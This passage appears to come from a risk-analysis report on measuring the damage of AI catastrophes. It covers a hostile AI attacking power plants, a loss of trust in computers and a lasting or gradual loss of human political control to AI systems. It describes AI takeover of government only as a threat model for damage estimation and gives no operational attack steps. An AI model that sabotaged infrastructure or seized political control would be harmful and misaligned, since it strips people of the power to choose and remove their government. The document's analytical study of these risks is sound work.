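Power companies use different machines and software, so an attack that works at one plant may fail at the next. Lloyd's also notes that it is hard to destroy large numbers of generators through software, and that most of the damaged ones could be repaired. An AI system might adapt its methods faster than a human team, but it would still have to find a weakness in each kind of plant.

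A nationwide blackout would be harder to model. Multiplying the regional losses by three or four wouldn't account for losing the help that the rest of the country gives in the original scenario, including electricity from neighboring regions. Hospital generators would also run out of fuel if nobody could deliver more. Cold War analysts faced the same problem when they tried to learn about nuclear war from earthquakes and floods.

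### Outcomes that no damage model fits

Even if engineers removed a hostile AI system, people might no longer trust their computers. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2014) modeled a similar loss of trust in its Sybil Logic Bomb scenario, in which a fault corrupts a database product used by companies worldwide. Business leaders, investors and consumers lose trust in information technology, and the economy turns down. In the more extreme versions, the damage is almost as severe as that of the financial crisis of 2007 to 2012. An analyst could use this model to estimate the economic effects of lost trust, but it assumes that people are still in charge.

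No existing damage model fits a lasting loss of human political control. The blackout study adds up the difference between the output the country would have had, Y*, and the output it actually has, Y:

loss = Σ (Y*ₜ − Yₜ)

If AI systems took over the government and ran the economy more productively than people had, Y would be larger than Y*, and the model would record a negative loss, which is a benefit. A casualty model might record no casualties, because the new rulers might have no reason to kill anyone.

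Recovery would also have to be measured differently. After a blackout it means that power and output are back to normal, whereas after a loss of political control it would mean that people could again choose and remove their government. Histories of how people lived under occupations and dictatorships, and of how those regimes ended, would be a sensible place to start. But human rulers grow old, quarrel with one another and depend on soldiers who may change sides, and an AI system might have none of these weaknesses.

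A gradual loss of control is even harder to model, because a conditional analysis needs a date from which to count deaths or years of recovery. If people handed over one decision at a time, they might not agree on when they had lost control, or even that they had. An analyst could still ask which decisions people had given up and what it would take to get each one back. The scales in RAND's 2024 assessment could describe such losses, but nobody has the data to estimate how long they would last.
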